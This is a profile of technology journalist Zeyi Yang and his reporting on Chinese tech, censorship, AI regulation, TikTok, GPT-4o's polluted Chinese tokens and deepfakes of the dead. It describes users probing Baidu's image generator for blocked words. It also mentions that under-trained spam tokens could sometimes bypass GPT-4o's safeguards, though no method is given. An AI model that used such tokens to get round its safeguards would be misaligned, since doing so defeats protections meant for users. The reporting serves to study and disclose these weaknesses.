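# Zeyi Yang: reporting on Chinese technology at Protocol, MIT Technology Review and WIRED

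## Training, first reporting and Protocol, 2020–2022

Zeyi Yang is a journalist who explains Chinese technology to English-language readers. He is best known for reporting on Chinese artificial intelligence and censorship, first at MIT Technology Review, where he wrote the weekly newsletter China Report, and later at WIRED. NüVoices, a group that produces a podcast on China, wrote in April 2023 that the newsletter "bridges the Chinese tech industry and readers in the English-speaking world". Before joining MIT Technology Review, he freelanced during the Covid-19 pandemic and then worked at Protocol, a technology news site that closed in 2022.

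Much of his later reporting is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. During training on large amounts of text, a model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next fragment of a word). Software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. After a very large number of these adjustments, the model can generate text by picking a likely next fragment, adding it to the passage and predicting again. Developers usually train the model further on example answers and human ratings, so that it learns to respond to requests and to decline some of them.

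Chinese rules also make internet companies responsible for policing what their services show, a duty known as platform liability, so the state need not read every post itself. In 2021 China issued rules on recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose which posts or videos a user sees next. These rules gave companies new obligations to intervene in what they recommend, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank. Article 6 requires them to "uphold mainstream value orientations", a much vaguer standard than a list of banned words. A company that doesn't know exactly what is forbidden, and is penalized for allowing it, has good reason to delete too much.

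### Pandemic reporting and freelance work

Yang has a degree from Peking University and a master's from Columbia University, where he studied journalism and international affairs. *Protocol hires Yang to cover China technology* (Roush, 2021), a hiring notice on the business journalism trade site Talking Biz News, gives both degrees. In the spring of 2020 Yang was a journalist and podcast producer in New York. Columbia Journalism Review listed his subjects as immigration, race, LGBTQ issues "and everything related to China".

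In April 2020, Yang wrote an opinion essay for Columbia Journalism Review, *Pandemic coverage and information gaps*, that is the best early evidence of how he works. He argued, mostly by comparing dates, that American newsrooms kept rediscovering facts about Covid-19 that Chinese outlets had reported weeks or months earlier.

Loss of smell is his fullest example. The New York Times ran a headline about it on March 22, 2020, and CNN and the Washington Post ran similar ones, apparently prompted by statements from ear, nose and throat specialists in Britain and the United States. Yang found the same symptom in a Wuhan television station's February 3 report on a survivor who had largely lost smell and taste. On February 14, a news site owned by the Wuhan government reported on a survivor in Macau who had no other symptom. On February 27, Caixin, a Chinese publication praised for its investigations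 of the epidemic, covered research on the disease's neurological effects, including the loss of these senses. The Caixin item matters most because the research was in English and free to read on medRxiv, a site for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, so language cannot have been the only obstacle.

His other, shorter examples compare when Chinese and American media covered the same problems. Chinese media reported in late January that people without symptoms could spread the infection, and the national government then revised its official medical opinion to include them as a source of infection. In the United States, the subject mostly reached headlines in early or mid-March. A well-known doctor told China's state broadcaster on February 5 that 50 to 70 percent of infected patients could test negative, but American domestic media gave the problem little attention until the end of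 March. Chinese outlets also reported early that the disease could kill young people, after several young doctors died of it, including the 34-year-old whistleblower Li Wenliang. American newsrooms reported that warning in March, at about the time they were covering spring-break crowds in Florida.

Yang's explanation, unlike the dates he reported, is an argument, and it relies on two people he interviewed. Rui Zhong, of the Wilson Center's Kissinger Institute on China, called the problem a "pragmatic information gap" and said national reporters in the United States were so occupied with the 2020 election that they gave little room to usable facts from abroad. Tony Lin, a Beijing-born video journalist at the news site Quartz, suspected a habit of treating Asian countries as too foreign to learn from. On March 6 Lin had posted a list of what he had seen in China, including overfull hospitals,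 mass unemployment and false cures, and other journalists told him they had not known how bad things would get. Lin thought reporters could distrust Beijing's official figures and still look at China "as a normal society just like ours".

The dates are better supported than the general claim. Yang chose facts that proved right and did not count the early Chinese reports that proved wrong, so his examples cannot show how well an American editor would have done by following the Chinese press in February. He also conceded that USA Today and the Washington Post had mentioned symptomless infection fairly early, and that the tests might have improved after the doctor spoke. Still, the smell example is hard to explain away. Someone who read local Chinese news and knew that American readers had not seen it could have found the example without an inside source.

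Yang also used this skill to help other reporters. According to Roush, he "brokered and interpreted interviews with Wuhan locals" for journalists at other publications, which Roush does not name. Published stories seldom mention this kind of work. RADII's *Wǒ Men Podcast*, a programme on life in China, devoted an episode to the news assistants who do it full-time for foreign media. They are Chinese passport holders who find interviewees, arrange and translate the interviews, and sometimes report and write whole stories without a byline. Yang did much the same work as a freelancer. The person who arranges and interprets an interview strongly influences which residents foreign readers hear from and how their words are translated.

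In June 2020 he became a reporting fellow at Rest of World, a news site on technology outside the West, where he covered startups and entrepreneurs. Technology became the main subject of his work. He also continued to freelance for publications including the South China Morning Post and Nikkei Asian Review.

Yang covered LGBTQ life in China throughout this period, partly in Chinese. As a side project, Yang co-founded 无所不JI, a Mandarin podcast that tells LGBTIQ stories from the country. By November 2022, one episode had drawn more than 300,000 views on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Zeyi Yang* (2022). On the evening of July 6, 2021, WeChat, the country's most popular social media service, deleted accounts on LGBTQ topics run by university students and non-governmental groups. In the Los Angeles Times' *WeChat in China shuts down LGBTQ-related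 accounts* (2021), the founder of one such group estimated that dozens of accounts or more were deleted, all at about 10 p.m. WeChat told the account holders that they had broken rules but gave no details. It was unclear whether the authorities had ordered the deletions. When platforms are liable for what users post, outsiders usually can't tell whether a company is following an order or guessing at what the authorities want.

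NüVoices also credits Yang with awards from three journalists' associations but gives no titles or years. It mentions that he has worked as a translator and fact-checker.

### Protocol and its China team

Protocol hired Yang in January 2021. Robert Allbritton, the publisher of the political news outlet Politico, had started the site in February 2020 to cover what its executive editor, Tim Grieve, called "the people, power, and politics of tech" (quoted in Benton, 2020). The plan was to repeat what had worked at Politico: recruit good writers from leading publications, and pay for them with advertising and expensive subscriptions (Columbia Journalism Review, *Protocol layoffs raise some troubling questions*, 2020). The pandemic arrived within weeks of the launch, and by April Benton was writing about layoffs at Protocol for the Nieman Foundation at Harvard. The site let 13 people go, about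 a third of its staff.

The China team was a second venture by the same owner. Politico (2021) announced it on January 14, 2021 as Protocol | China, which would cover technology and policy in the country, including how Beijing regulates the industry. David Wertime, who had been writing Politico's China Watcher newsletter, gave it up in February to run the team. Protocol | China launched on January 27, eight days after Roush reported Yang's hiring.

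The team published articles on Protocol's site and a weekly newsletter on Chinese technology. It also sold a subscription data service to investors and people who handle companies' relations with government. Clara Wang, the team's lead data scientist until November 2021, describes her work on the service in *Protocol China Data Analyses and Articles* (Wang, 2021). She wrote programs that collected public data, most of it in Chinese, then cleaned and translated the results. She built a working prototype in five months, and each month she wrote two research reports in English from the Chinese data. Her article for the launch examined TC260, the Chinese committee that issues technical standards for information security and cybersecurity. She later worked with the reporter Shen Lu to analyse technology companies' share offerings on Shanghai's Star Market.

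Telum Media's trade notice, *Yang Zeyi joins Protocol (New York)*, lists Yang as a tech reporter covering China's technology scene and its companies. There is little record of what he published there. Protocol's site has stopped publishing, and Wang, for one, directs readers to archived copies of her articles. The clearest contemporary evidence for Yang's bylines is a few lines that Wertime wrote in China Watcher on February 4, 2021, a week after the launch.

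Wertime (2021), in *Beijing and Washington settle in to frosty silence*, credits Yang with a story on "the China tech tell-all app that big companies hate". He also mentions a "joint take", apparently by Yang and Shen Lu, on why Clubhouse, an app for live audio conversation, was suddenly popular among China's elites. Both subjects suit a reporter who follows what people in China do with an app as closely as what the government says about it. Wertime was advertising the stories, so he does not name the tell-all app or say whom Yang interviewed, which documents he had, or how anyone measured Clubhouse's popularity. His descriptions show what Yang covered in those first days but very little about his methods, for which the pandemic essay is a better guide.

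More detail survives from a Protocol story by Shen Lu, *I helped build ByteDance's censorship machine*, which shows platform liability from inside a company. In it, a former employee of ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, speaks under the pseudonym Li An. The account opens on the night Li Wenliang was dying in a Wuhan hospital, when Li An, like many other Chinese internet users, was refreshing Weibo for news of him. Li An's team built tools to help low-level moderators find "harmful and dangerous content" quickly, aiming to catch as much of it as possible with as few people as possible. The standard was ByteDance's own community guidelines. Li An could recall no major political trouble with the government in that time, "meaning we did our jobs".

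Li An's account is one person's memory, given under a pseudonym, so it cannot settle how ByteDance as a whole decided what to remove. But it describes unusually plainly how the duty to remove content worked. Li An said the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, often sent ByteDance directives, sometimes more than 100 in a day, which the company's teams had to apply. The team measured its success by the absence of complaints, and because moderators' time costs money, the company had a commercial reason to automate the search for content to remove. Companies that offered chatbots to the Chinese public would later face the same duty, with the added problem that the service itself writes the text.

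In 2021 the German publisher Axel Springer agreed to buy all of Politico, including Protocol, as Columbia Journalism Review reported, and the sale went through in October. Protocol, which had run independently, became part of Politico Media Group. Early in 2022 Protocol's president described growth and 25 new positions. But in November the group's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, told staff in a memo that it "did not make sense" to keep Protocol as a standalone business. About 60 staff were affected, according to Axios' *Protocol, the tech-focused website from Politico, to shutter* (2022). The website stopped publishing that month, and the flagship newsletter was to follow in December, according to The Fix's *Weekly Digest* (2022).

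In a report carried by the broadcaster KRDO, CNN blamed Protocol's closure on the pandemic, the sale and a weak market for advertising from big technology companies, which were also having a hard year. None of these reasons was specific to the China coverage. Yang had left before the closure and was at MIT Technology Review by July 2022.

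## The China Report newsletter and Chinese technology regulation, 2022–2024

At MIT Technology Review, Yang covered technology in China and East Asia. The magazine's short biography of him for one of its events listed semiconductors, electric vehicles, generative AI and social media among his subjects. One of his articles explained how the Twitter account "Teacher Li" became the central hub for information about protests in China. Others examined how Baidu's image generator handles Chinese material and how OpenAI's GPT-4o processes fragments of Chinese text.

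MIT Technology Review sent China Report to its English-speaking subscribers every Tuesday morning. An issue usually opened with Yang explaining one subject at some length, often with help from someone he had interviewed. Links to the week's other news from China followed, and then a section called "Lost in translation", in which he summarized an article from a Chinese-language publication. With these summaries, he did on a small scale what he had asked American newsrooms to do in his pandemic essay.

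Yang was at WIRED by January 2025, when MIT Technology Review filled his old beat. *MIT Tech Review hires Chen as a tech reporter* (Roush, 2025) reported on January 2 that Caiwei Chen would start the following week. Chen came from Rest of World, had written for Protocol and had a master's degree from Columbia, all places where Yang had also worked or studied.

### Angela Zhang's three phases

In the spring of 2024 Yang interviewed Angela Huyue Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, about her book *High Wire*. The book grew out of the Chinese government's campaign against large consumer internet companies between 2020 and 2022. The Wire China described it as an explanation of how Beijing regulates the technology sector.

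Zhang argues that Chinese technology policy almost always moves through three phases. At first regulators are lax, and companies can expand and compete. Regulators then crack down suddenly and harshly, which cuts profits sharply. Eventually they ease off again. Alibaba, the e-commerce company, went through all three phases. It grew for years with little interference. In November 2020 regulators halted the share offering of its finance affiliate, Ant Group, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba itself 18.2 billion yuan. By 2023 officials were courting private companies again. Zhang attributes such swings to the hierarchy of Chinese policymaking. Agencies follow signals from the top leadership, so they tend to hold back and then act in unison.

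In 2024 AI was in the lax phase, and Zhang thought this was because Beijing wanted China to lead in AI. After a Chinese court recognized copyright in an AI-generated picture, Zhang (2023) wrote that the authorities, "from the government to the courts", seemed fixated on that goal. She expected them to go on nurturing the industry "at all costs". In an academic paper, Zhang (2024) compared China's leniency with the approach of Europe and the United States and warned that it could let regulation lag so far behind the technology that accidents "and even disasters" followed.

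China still regulated AI while "sparing" it. By 2025, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025), the Cyberspace Administration had issued four sets of AI-specific regulations, covering areas such as synthetic media, generative AI services and the labelling of AI-generated content. Companies that offered chatbots to the public also carried platform liability. The leniency Zhang describes is easier to see in the burden on developers and the severity of enforcement than in the treatment of political speech.

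Yang took the model beyond the consumer internet companies it was based on by asking Zhang how it applied to newer sectors, above all AI. It fits these sectors imperfectly. National regulations began to rein in robotaxis when they were open to passengers in only a few Chinese cities, before any boom. The state also has a larger stake in AI than it had in food delivery or online shopping. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes governments at every level planning power stations together with data centres, and using procurement mandates and tax breaks to steer buyers towards Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. This spending gives the government more reason to regulate AI lightly, and more ways to control it without a public crackdown.

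The more serious objection is that Zhang's sequence predicts what comes next but not when, so it is compatible with a lenient period of any length. A Carnegie Endowment paper of July 2025 offers a competing account in four eras. Minimal regulation and heavy investment lasted from 2017 to early 2020, and a crackdown followed until late 2022. From then until early 2025, officials loosened restrictions to revive growth. The breakthrough of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek then opened a fourth era, labeled the "Crossroads Era" in the paper. The first three eras look much like Zhang's phases, but in the Carnegie account control tightens when officials see China as technologically strong. On that account, DeepSeek's success should have brought stricter rules closer, even if nothing had gone wrong.

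Zhang wrote before that paper appeared, but her work partly answers it by naming events that might end the leniency. Besides accidents, her 2023 essay mentions mass job losses in the creative industries and widespread public discontent. Observers could watch for these events, though they don't indicate when the leniency would end. Up to late 2026, regulators kept adding rules for AI without a campaign like the one of 2020–2022, so the record does not show which of the two accounts is right.

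### Four expectations for China's AI rules

In January 2024, three months before the interview, Yang had published an article with his own forecast for China's AI rules that year. The technology speaker Mark van Rijmenam summarizes its four points in *Navigating the AI Maze*: the drafting of a comprehensive AI law, a "negative list" of areas off limits to companies, third-party evaluation of AI models, and a lenient approach to copyright. By late 2026 China had enacted none of them in full.

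The government came closest to promising an AI law in its legislative plan for 2024, which scheduled a draft to go to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, within the year, according to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024). By November, the head of the office coordinating research for a possible law had said in a speech that the legislature would now take a "tolerant, cautious and gradual" approach. MLex's *China treads carefully on AI legislation amid US rivalry* (2024) linked this caution to competition with the United States and companies' demands for room to develop. The legislature also included AI in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, again without an official draft, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

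On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the government would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported this and added that China still had no unified national AI law. Three days later the Standing Committee closed a session at which it adopted laws on subjects including cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities. The only AI item in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) is the ratification of an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

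The delay doesn't contradict Yang, since he had pointed to the drafting of a law and van Rijmenam's summary already mentions difficulties with its scope and practicality. But anyone who took Yang's article to mean that a statute was imminent would have been wrong. At the statutory level, China has a single provision, Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, which requires the state to support AI innovation and strengthen ethical governance, risk prevention and security supervision. The Legal 500 notes that Article 20 sets no detailed duties for companies, although it gives later regulations a statutory basis.

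The negative list depended on the law, so it stalled when the law did. A negative list names the activities that need permission and leaves the rest comparatively free. A group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, proposed the list in an unofficial model law drafted by scholars, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). A second version, of April 2024, would have required a licence for AI activities on the list and only registration for everything else, to keep compliance costs down. One contributor to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* thought a list could add to the government's existing registry of algorithms and its security reviews of some generative AI products.

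Something similar did enter Chinese regulation through the rules on research ethics. Under measures issued in 2023, institutions review their own work, and outside experts must also review any activity on a high-risk list. The list includes AI that can mobilize public opinion, make highly autonomous decisions or integrate deeply with human beings, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. A company with a product on the list needs this expert review, which is different from a state licence.

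These reviews also come closest to the third-party evaluation that Yang expected, and his prediction was about half right. In April 2026 China issued trial measures on ethics review specifically for AI. The earlier draft, which Georgetown University's research center CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, would require companies, universities and other developers to set up an ethics committee or hire an outside one. The committee would confirm that the technology does not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. Developers could therefore meet the basic duty in-house, and outsiders would review the riskier cases. An ethics committee can also approve a project without running independent tests of the model.

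Yang judged the mood on copyright well, but the legislation has hardly changed. The intellectual property firm Rouse explained in 2024 that training a model on copyrighted works counts as reproduction under Chinese law and that no explicit exemption covers it. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, a scholars' draft from the same year translated by CSET, would have allowed such training in most cases and protected content that people make with AI's help. That draft never became law either. The courts have been friendlier. The ruling that prompted Zhang's 2023 essay gave the user of an image generator copyright in the result, though a lawyer quoted by Rouse cautioned that judges would decide such cases one at a time.

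More than two years later, the question of training data was still open. In July 2026 two Chinese legal scholars, Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin, listed clear rules on its lawful use among the tasks for the next three to five years. Their China Daily interview, *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), also offers a reason for the repeated delays to a national AI law. They argue that AI's uses and risks differ so much between industries that China does better to write targeted rules first, learn from courts and local pilots, and pass a national law once conditions are right. In September the government announced plans to refine intellectual property rules for AI. *China's IP strategy adapts to AI era* (2026), also in China Daily, describes a change meant to secure ownership of software while developers are still building it, which would not by itself make training on other people's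 work legal.

The targeted approach has produced rules that Yang's four points did not anticipate. On April 10, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued provisional measures on AI services that imitate human companions. Some users in China have had relationships with a personalized AI partner for months or years, and regulators now treat emotional dependence as a separate risk category, according to an analysis from the University of Cologne. *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, uses the same rules to examine whether Chinese companies can resist the state at all. Between 2024 and 2026, the regulation that mattered came from agencies addressing one problem at a time, so a forecast built around one comprehensive statute missed most of it.

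### The argument over TikTok

Yang also took part in the American debate over TikTok. On March 23, 2023, members of Congress questioned the company's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, for five hours about the app's independence from the Chinese Communist Party. Less than three weeks later, Yang was the guest on the NüVoices podcast episode *What the West Gets Wrong about TikTok with Zeyi Yang* (2023).

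As its title suggests, the episode criticized how members of Congress and the Western media had oversimplified the debate about TikTok. It discussed whether the app was really "digital fentanyl", a phrase that casts it as an addictive drug from abroad, and which concerns about the app and ByteDance were valid. NüVoices published these questions in its show notes without Yang's answers, so the written record does not establish which concerns he accepted or what he thought of a ban.

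Quartz made a similar complaint at the time, pointing out that a Saudi prince had long held stakes in Twitter and Snapchat, and that Russian oligarchs had invested in Twitter and Facebook, so foreign money alone did not set TikTok apart. But a shareholder has much less power over an app than the company that runs it. BuzzFeed News had reported that ByteDance engineers in China had access to American users' data, despite TikTok's assurances to the contrary, and Chew confirmed this at the hearing. Gizmodo had also published leaked messaging guidance in which TikTok told its representatives to "downplay the China association". The Dispatch's *The Cool Kids Are Wrong About TikTok* (2023) argued that Congress was, for once, right, and said Chew had dodged questions about alleged spying.

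The other concern about TikTok is that Beijing could influence what users see. Li An's account in Protocol had described ByteDance staff applying a stream of government directives to its services in China, which makes it reasonable to ask whether the company could refuse a request about its services elsewhere. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency cites Romania, whose constitutional court annulled an election in 2024 after an influence operation on TikTok, and warns that nothing deters a repeat if it would suit Russian or Chinese aims. The Romanian case is better evidence that outsiders can exploit the app than that ByteDance would manipulate the feed on Beijing's orders. The concern about user data had firmer support in 2023, because the company's chief executive had conceded the main fact.

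In April 2024 the United States passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban on the app. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, mainly because of the same concern, that China could collect Americans' data, and TikTok then shut down in the country for about 14 hours, according to the public broadcaster KQED. President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement during negotiations over a sale. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over American users' data and the recommendation algorithm in the United States. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each own 15 percent of it. ByteDance kept just under 20 percent, along with the advertising and e-commerce business.

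## Tests of what AI systems block and learn in Chinese, 2022–2024

In two of his AI stories for MIT Technology Review, Yang reported tests that any reader of Chinese could repeat. In 2022 people typed words into an image generator from the Chinese technology company Baidu to see which it blocked, and in 2024 a student read through the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o. For his story on companies that sell AI likenesses of the dead, Yang relied on interviews.

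### ERNIE-ViLG's blocked words

Baidu's ERNIE-ViLG makes pictures from written descriptions. The company released a demo on its own platform in late August 2022 and later on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It was good at Chinese subjects. One Chinese video creator compared pictures of historical figures, celebrities and food, and found ERNIE-ViLG's more accurate than those from the Western tools Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

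Users found the blocked words by trial and error. If a prompt contained one, the Hugging Face demo returned the message "Sensitive words found. Please enter again" instead of a picture. Badiucao, a Chinese-Australian political cartoonist, was among the first to notice because he started with the subjects of his own cartoons. By September 12 the demo was showing a different message, that the content "doesn't meet relevant rules", with no mention of sensitive words.

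Yang's story, *There's no Tiananmen Square in the new Chinese image-making AI*, includes the magazine's own test. The demo blocked the names of Xi Jinping, Mao Zedong and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, as well as the word "revolution" and "climb walls", a Chinese expression for using a VPN to get around internet blocks. It also blocked Tiananmen Square, probably because of the 1989 massacre. It allowed "democracy" and "government" by themselves but blocked "democracy Middle East" and "British government", so the filter probably checked combinations as well as single words.

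Yang pointed out that Western tools have limits too. DALL-E 2 prohibited sexual content, the faces of public figures and images of medical treatment. The Decoder's *China's Baidu blocks political content for its image AI* made the same comparison and added that the Western restrictions might be less comprehensive and strict. A refusal to draw Xi Jinping is weak evidence of political censorship, since DALL-E 2 would not have drawn a president's face either. Refusals to draw "revolution" or a public square are better evidence, because they fall outside those DALL-E 2 categories.

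Badiucao objected to both kinds of limit, but he distinguished between limits based on commonly agreed moral standards and those a government imposes to protect itself. Giada Pistilli, the principal ethicist at Hugging Face, thought the line was harder to draw because laws and cultures differ. She wanted Baidu to publish its reasons. Unlike the developers of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, Baidu had no public moderation policy for its model, ERNIE-ViLG, and it declined to comment to the magazine.

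As with WeChat's deletions in 2021, outsiders could not tell whether the company or the government had chosen what to block. Yang explained that Chinese social media companies build lists of blocked words from government instructions and their own decisions. The block on Robin Li's name suggests that Baidu added at least one entry for its own reasons.

The test also reveals little about the model itself. The error messages suggest a service filter, a check outside the model that blocks or deletes a request or an answer. The filter hid what the model would have drawn, so the model might also have had trained-in censorship, meaning it had learned to avoid political topics. The magazine gave examples of blocked words but didn't say how many words it had tried, so the test can't show how long the list of blocked words was.

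Baidu's later chatbot, also called Ernie, was less consistent. In September 2023 a tester asked it in English about Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president. According to Hong Kong Free Press' *Talk about something else* (2023), the answer credited her with "significant contributions to Taiwan's democratic development", which is far from Beijing's position. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders later put the same questions, in simplified Chinese, to Ernie, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen from accounts set to New York. Its report, *Controlling information in the age of AI*, concludes that propaganda and censorship are "baked into" Chinese chatbots.

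Yang ended his 2022 story by arguing that Chinese AI models might thrive under censorship, as Chinese social media had, because they were "too useful to give up". That prediction has held up well. By the time of the RSF tests, DeepSeek claimed more than 600 million users.

### GPT-4o's Chinese tokens

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, with a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the tokens a language model reads and writes. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a word or a whole phrase. Longer tokens let the model process a text in fewer steps, which makes it cheaper to use, since developers often charge by the token.

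The usual method of building the vocabulary is to repeatedly merge the neighbouring pieces that occur together most often. Suppose the only text is "low low low lot". The program starts from single letters. The pair "l" and "o" occurs four times, more than any other, so "lo" becomes a token. The pair "lo" and "w" then occurs three times, so "low" becomes a token too. "Lot" still takes two tokens, "lo" and "t". The merging continues until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer has chosen, about 200,000 tokens for GPT-4o. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so merging can turn an entire phrase into one token if it recurs often enough in exactly the same form.

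According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 729*, Tianle Cai found on May 14 that most of GPT-4o's longest Chinese tokens came from spam and pornography. Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton University, had extracted the 100 longest from OpenAI's public token library and posted the list online. Yang reported the finding three days later in a story that Griffin (2024) reposted as *OpenAI's GPT-4o Chinese training data was riddled with porn and spam*. Only three of the 100 tokens were common enough for everyday conversation. The other 97 were related to gambling or pornography, and the longest was an advertisement for free Japanese porn videos.

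Yang's other interviewees helped narrow down the cause. Zhengyang Geng, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, said the longest Chinese tokens in OpenAI's previous tokenizer were ordinary terms such as "life cycles". Deedy Das, an AI investor who had worked on Google Search, looked at the longest Hindi and Bengali tokens and found mostly words from the news. The problem was therefore new and did not affect every language OpenAI had added.

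The suspected source was hijacked websites, where spammers insert advertisements for pornography and gambling into unrelated pages so that search engines will index them. Google had indexed one such page on a US National Institutes of Health website, and the name of the porn site it listed also appeared in at least five of GPT-4o's tokens. Cai thought OpenAI might not have cleaned its Chinese data properly. Das said, "I just don't think they did the work in this case". Neither had seen the data, and the story contains no explanation from OpenAI.

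A tokenizer trained on different Chinese text picks up different phrases. In a 2023 post about the Chinese model Baichuan, suchenzang (2023) counted about 1,500 tokens of three or more Chinese characters, among them "wear mask", "Communist Party of China" and "General Secretary Xi Jinping". State media can also influence models made abroad. Waight and Yang (2026), writing in Nature, argue that institutions can affect AI systems they don't regulate by influencing the material that goes into them. (That Yang is Eddie Yang, not Zeyi.)

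The 97 spam tokens among the 100 on Cai's list do not mean that over 90 percent of the Chinese training text was spam. A vocabulary lists each string once, however often it occurs. Sorting by length also favours spam, because spammers paste the same phrase onto many pages while ordinary writers vary their sentences. Most common Chinese words have only one or two characters and would never reach the top of such a list. *OpenAI's Chinese problem*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, went further than the list and assessed the quality of China's information resources overall in response to Yang's follow-up newsletter.

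The model may also have learned from cleaner text than the tokenizer did. Developers usually train the tokenizer early and may keep filtering the model's data for months. Sander Land, an engineer at the AI company Cohere, told Yang that this can leave "under-trained" tokens, which are in the vocabulary but rarely appear in the model's training text. When Geng asked GPT-4o to translate some of the spam tokens, it produced words that were not in his prompt. He also found that using such tokens could sometimes bypass the model's safeguards.

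Later tests support this part of the story. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, asked GPT models to repeat and explain Chinese tokens. GPT-4o correctly repeated 96 percent of normal tokens but only 54 percent of polluted ones, and correctly explained 88 percent of normal tokens but only 44 percent of polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, which used the older tokenizer, repeated every string. GPT-4.1, a newer model that shares GPT-4o's vocabulary, did about as badly as GPT-4o.

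For a more systematic count of the spam in the same paper, twelve native speakers labelled the Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary, using search results for the obscure ones. According to the abstract, pornography and gambling make up more than 23 percent of long Chinese tokens, meaning those with more than two characters. But the detailed results for tokens of that length are 13.2 percent pornography and 27.7 percent gambling, or about 41 percent together. The 23 percent matches the share for tokens of two or more characters, which also includes games, video sites and odd phrases. With shorter tokens included, both shares are well below Cai's 97 percent. Chinese developers' vocabularies were much cleaner, with polluted tokens of every kind making up 1 percent of Qwen's long Chinese tokens and 0.17 percent of DeepSeek's.

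These figures are shares of a vocabulary. To estimate how much polluted text the training data contained, Zhang and colleagues used the tokens' ID numbers. A tokenizer generally merges frequent strings first, so a low number usually means a common string. The researchers trained tokenizers on open datasets, where they could count every string, and fitted a curve relating ID number to frequency. They applied the curve to token 185,946, the name of a Japanese pornographic actress, and estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5 percent of GPT-4o's training data (the paper's introduction says Chinese training data). When they mixed such pages into an open dataset at that rate, her name became token 181,497, close to its actual number.

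The 0.5 percent estimate covers only pages related to one performer, not all the spam, and nobody outside OpenAI can check it. The researchers checked their method on mC4, an open collection of web text. They estimated that 3.1 percent of its Chinese text was polluted, but the true figure was 2.1 percent.

*Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 25.4 percent for the same collection. The figure differs largely because it counts only tokens of three or more characters. The audit, which cites Yang's story as one of its motives, also covers Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use for training. By this measure, pollution in Common Crawl's Chinese pages rose from 34.8 percent in February 2024 to 79.5 percent in February 2026. Five Chinese datasets with more selective sources or stricter filtering were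 all below 1 percent, which supports Das's view that the spam isn't very hard to remove. OpenAI still had the problem in January 2026, when users of its coding tool Codex began reporting Chinese gambling phrases in their output.

### AI likenesses of dead relatives

Earlier in May 2024, Yang reported on Chinese companies that sell moving, talking likenesses of dead people. An extract in Slashdot's *Deepfakes of Your Dead Loved Ones Are a Booming Chinese Business* begins with Sun Kai, who video-calls a replica of his dead mother once a week. He talks about work pressure and things he doesn't discuss with his wife. The replica occasionally makes a remark, such as telling him to take care of himself.

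Sun also has a stake in the business as a cofounder of Silicon Intelligence, one of the companies selling the product, as Yang wrote in that week's China Report, *China has a flourishing market for deepfakes that clone the dead* (MIT Technology Review, 2024). His calls show how the product works, but he is a poor guide to what ordinary customers think. An earlier report by Walsh (2023) has a better example, a grieving father named Wu. In a slightly robotic voice, the likeness of his son tells him that it knows he feels guilty and helpless. Wu hoped to eventually have a full virtual reality replica that would recognize him as its father.

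Customers usually supply a few videos of the dead person and as much biographical detail as they like, sometimes a whole book. One AI system reproduces the face and voice, and a large language model writes the replies. The first products were looped videos, but by 2024 customers could hold a conversation on a phone or tablet. In the NPR interview *People are creating deepfakes of their dead relatives* (Texas Public Radio, 2024), Yang said the likenesses could make small gestures but not show much emotion. He said a replica of someone's grandmother might also suddenly start talking like somebody else, and he did not expect a solution soon. Some companies told Walsh that 30 seconds of recordings were enough. Sun, who worked with the technology, regretted having so few videos of his mother.

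Yang told NPR that the price had dropped from $1,000–$2,000 to about $150 within a year. His newsletter gave a range of a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, so $150 was probably the cheap end of the market. At least half a dozen companies sold such products. The two he interviewed said they had served more than 2,000 clients between them. *Conversing With the Departed*, a summary of his story, names them as Silicon Intelligence and Super Brain.

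Silicon Intelligence's chief executive, Sima Huapeng, told Yang that about a third of the "resurrections" he had worked on were of writers, celebrities, religious leaders and other public figures. One was of Mei Lanfang, a Peking opera singer who died in 1961. His likeness spoke at a 2023 opera festival in his hometown about how much the city had changed. The company also made likenesses of living people, including a 92-year-old entrepreneur who wanted to leave his stories to his family.

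The dead cannot agree to any of this. Yang said most companies asked for explicit consent from immediate family, and some wanted every surviving relative to agree. But a company cannot know how many relatives there are, so it relies on the customer's honesty. Even if all the relatives agree, they might approve something the dead person would have hated. The companies said they refused some requests, such as those from people who asked whether a likeness could convince a bank that someone was still alive.

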